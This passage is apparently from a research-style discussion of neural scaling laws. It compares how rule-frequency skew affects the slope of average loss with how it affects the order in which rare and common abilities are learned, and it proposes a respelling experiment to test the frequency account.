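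Except for superposition, these results concern the slope of the average loss and leave open whether a model learns common abilities before rare ones. The grammar shows how the questions of slope and learning order can have different answers. The table uses the next-token prediction formula, with eight rules per symbol and v = 32, to give the data needed at any level from the second up, relative to the amount needed with uniform rules.

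| Skew exponent s | Slope of average loss | Data to learn the most common rule | Data to learn the rarest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −1/3 | 0.05 | 3.3 |

At s = 2, the network needs 64 times as much data to learn the rarest rule as the most common one. The average learning curve still has the same slope as with uniform rules, so its slope does not show this effect of skew.

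The rarest rule is about 12 times less common at s = 2 than in uniform data, but learning it takes only 3.3 times as much data. The increase is smaller than 12-fold because the last token in skewed data more often comes from a common rule, which raises the sum of squared frequencies and strengthens the correlations that reveal the rare rules. The same sum set the initial overlap in the sign task, where common skills also helped with rare ones.

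The one-third law is even less informative about timing, because its derivation tracks the overall size of the scores rather than separate abilities. Softmax and cross-entropy don't remove the delay for rare items either. GPT-2 Small used both, yet barely improved on the rarest tokens when trained with SGD. Most points in the random walks were about equally common, so there was little frequency order to find.

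Only superposition removed the order of learning as well as the effect of skew on the slope. If language models behaved the same way, they would learn rare tokens alongside common ones. Measured learning times for individual tokens suggest otherwise, at least on average.

### A reply from the frequency account, and a test

A defender of the quantization model could reply that the theory concerns the frequencies of skills, and that words and production rules don't have to be skills. Even when all the rules are equally common, the grammar produces more patterns at each higher level, and each pattern is rarer. This kind of branching gave positions in Connect Four Zipfian frequencies. The frequencies of the patterns that matter for prediction could therefore follow a power law even when the rules are uniform, and a slope of −1/3 would then mean that the power law has exponent s = 1.5.

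A similar reply applies to the measurements on text. In Dębowski's Santa Fe process, Zipfian facts alone make the next token easier to predict as the context grows. If every document had its own set of such facts, the uncertainty would fall as context length to the power −(s−1)/s. The value of γ for TinyStories would then imply an s of about 1.48. So a power law in context length could itself result from skew.

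These replies are reasonable, but they make the frequency account hard to test if s can only be inferred from the slope. The grammar is also evidence against the simplest version of the first reply. A network that treats xy and zz as the same symbol has far fewer things to learn than there are patterns, so the frequencies of the patterns don't directly give the amount of data it needs.

A better test would change the skew of real text and measure both the slope and the learning times. For example, researchers could replace each common word with several made-up spellings, using more spellings for more common words. If each document used only one spelling of a word, the word frequencies would become flatter while the word order and the links between distant words stayed the same. The researchers could then train one model on the original text and one on the altered text, and record when each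 model learned each token. They would also need to sort the tokens by frequency and by how much context a model needs to predict them.

All the accounts except superposition allow the words with new spellings to be learned later, but they differ on how the average loss should fall. If word frequencies set the slope of the loss curve, the slope should change by about the amount expected from the new value of s. If the distance between related words sets the slope, it should stay the same, and the loss curves for different context lengths should still line up with the original β and γ. Under the one-third law, both models should have an exponent near 1/3 when we measure training time by the sum of the learning rates.

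A change in slope would strongly support the frequency account. No change would be harder to interpret, because new spellings flatten the frequencies of words and of facts about those words but leave skills such as addition or subject-verb agreement as common as before.
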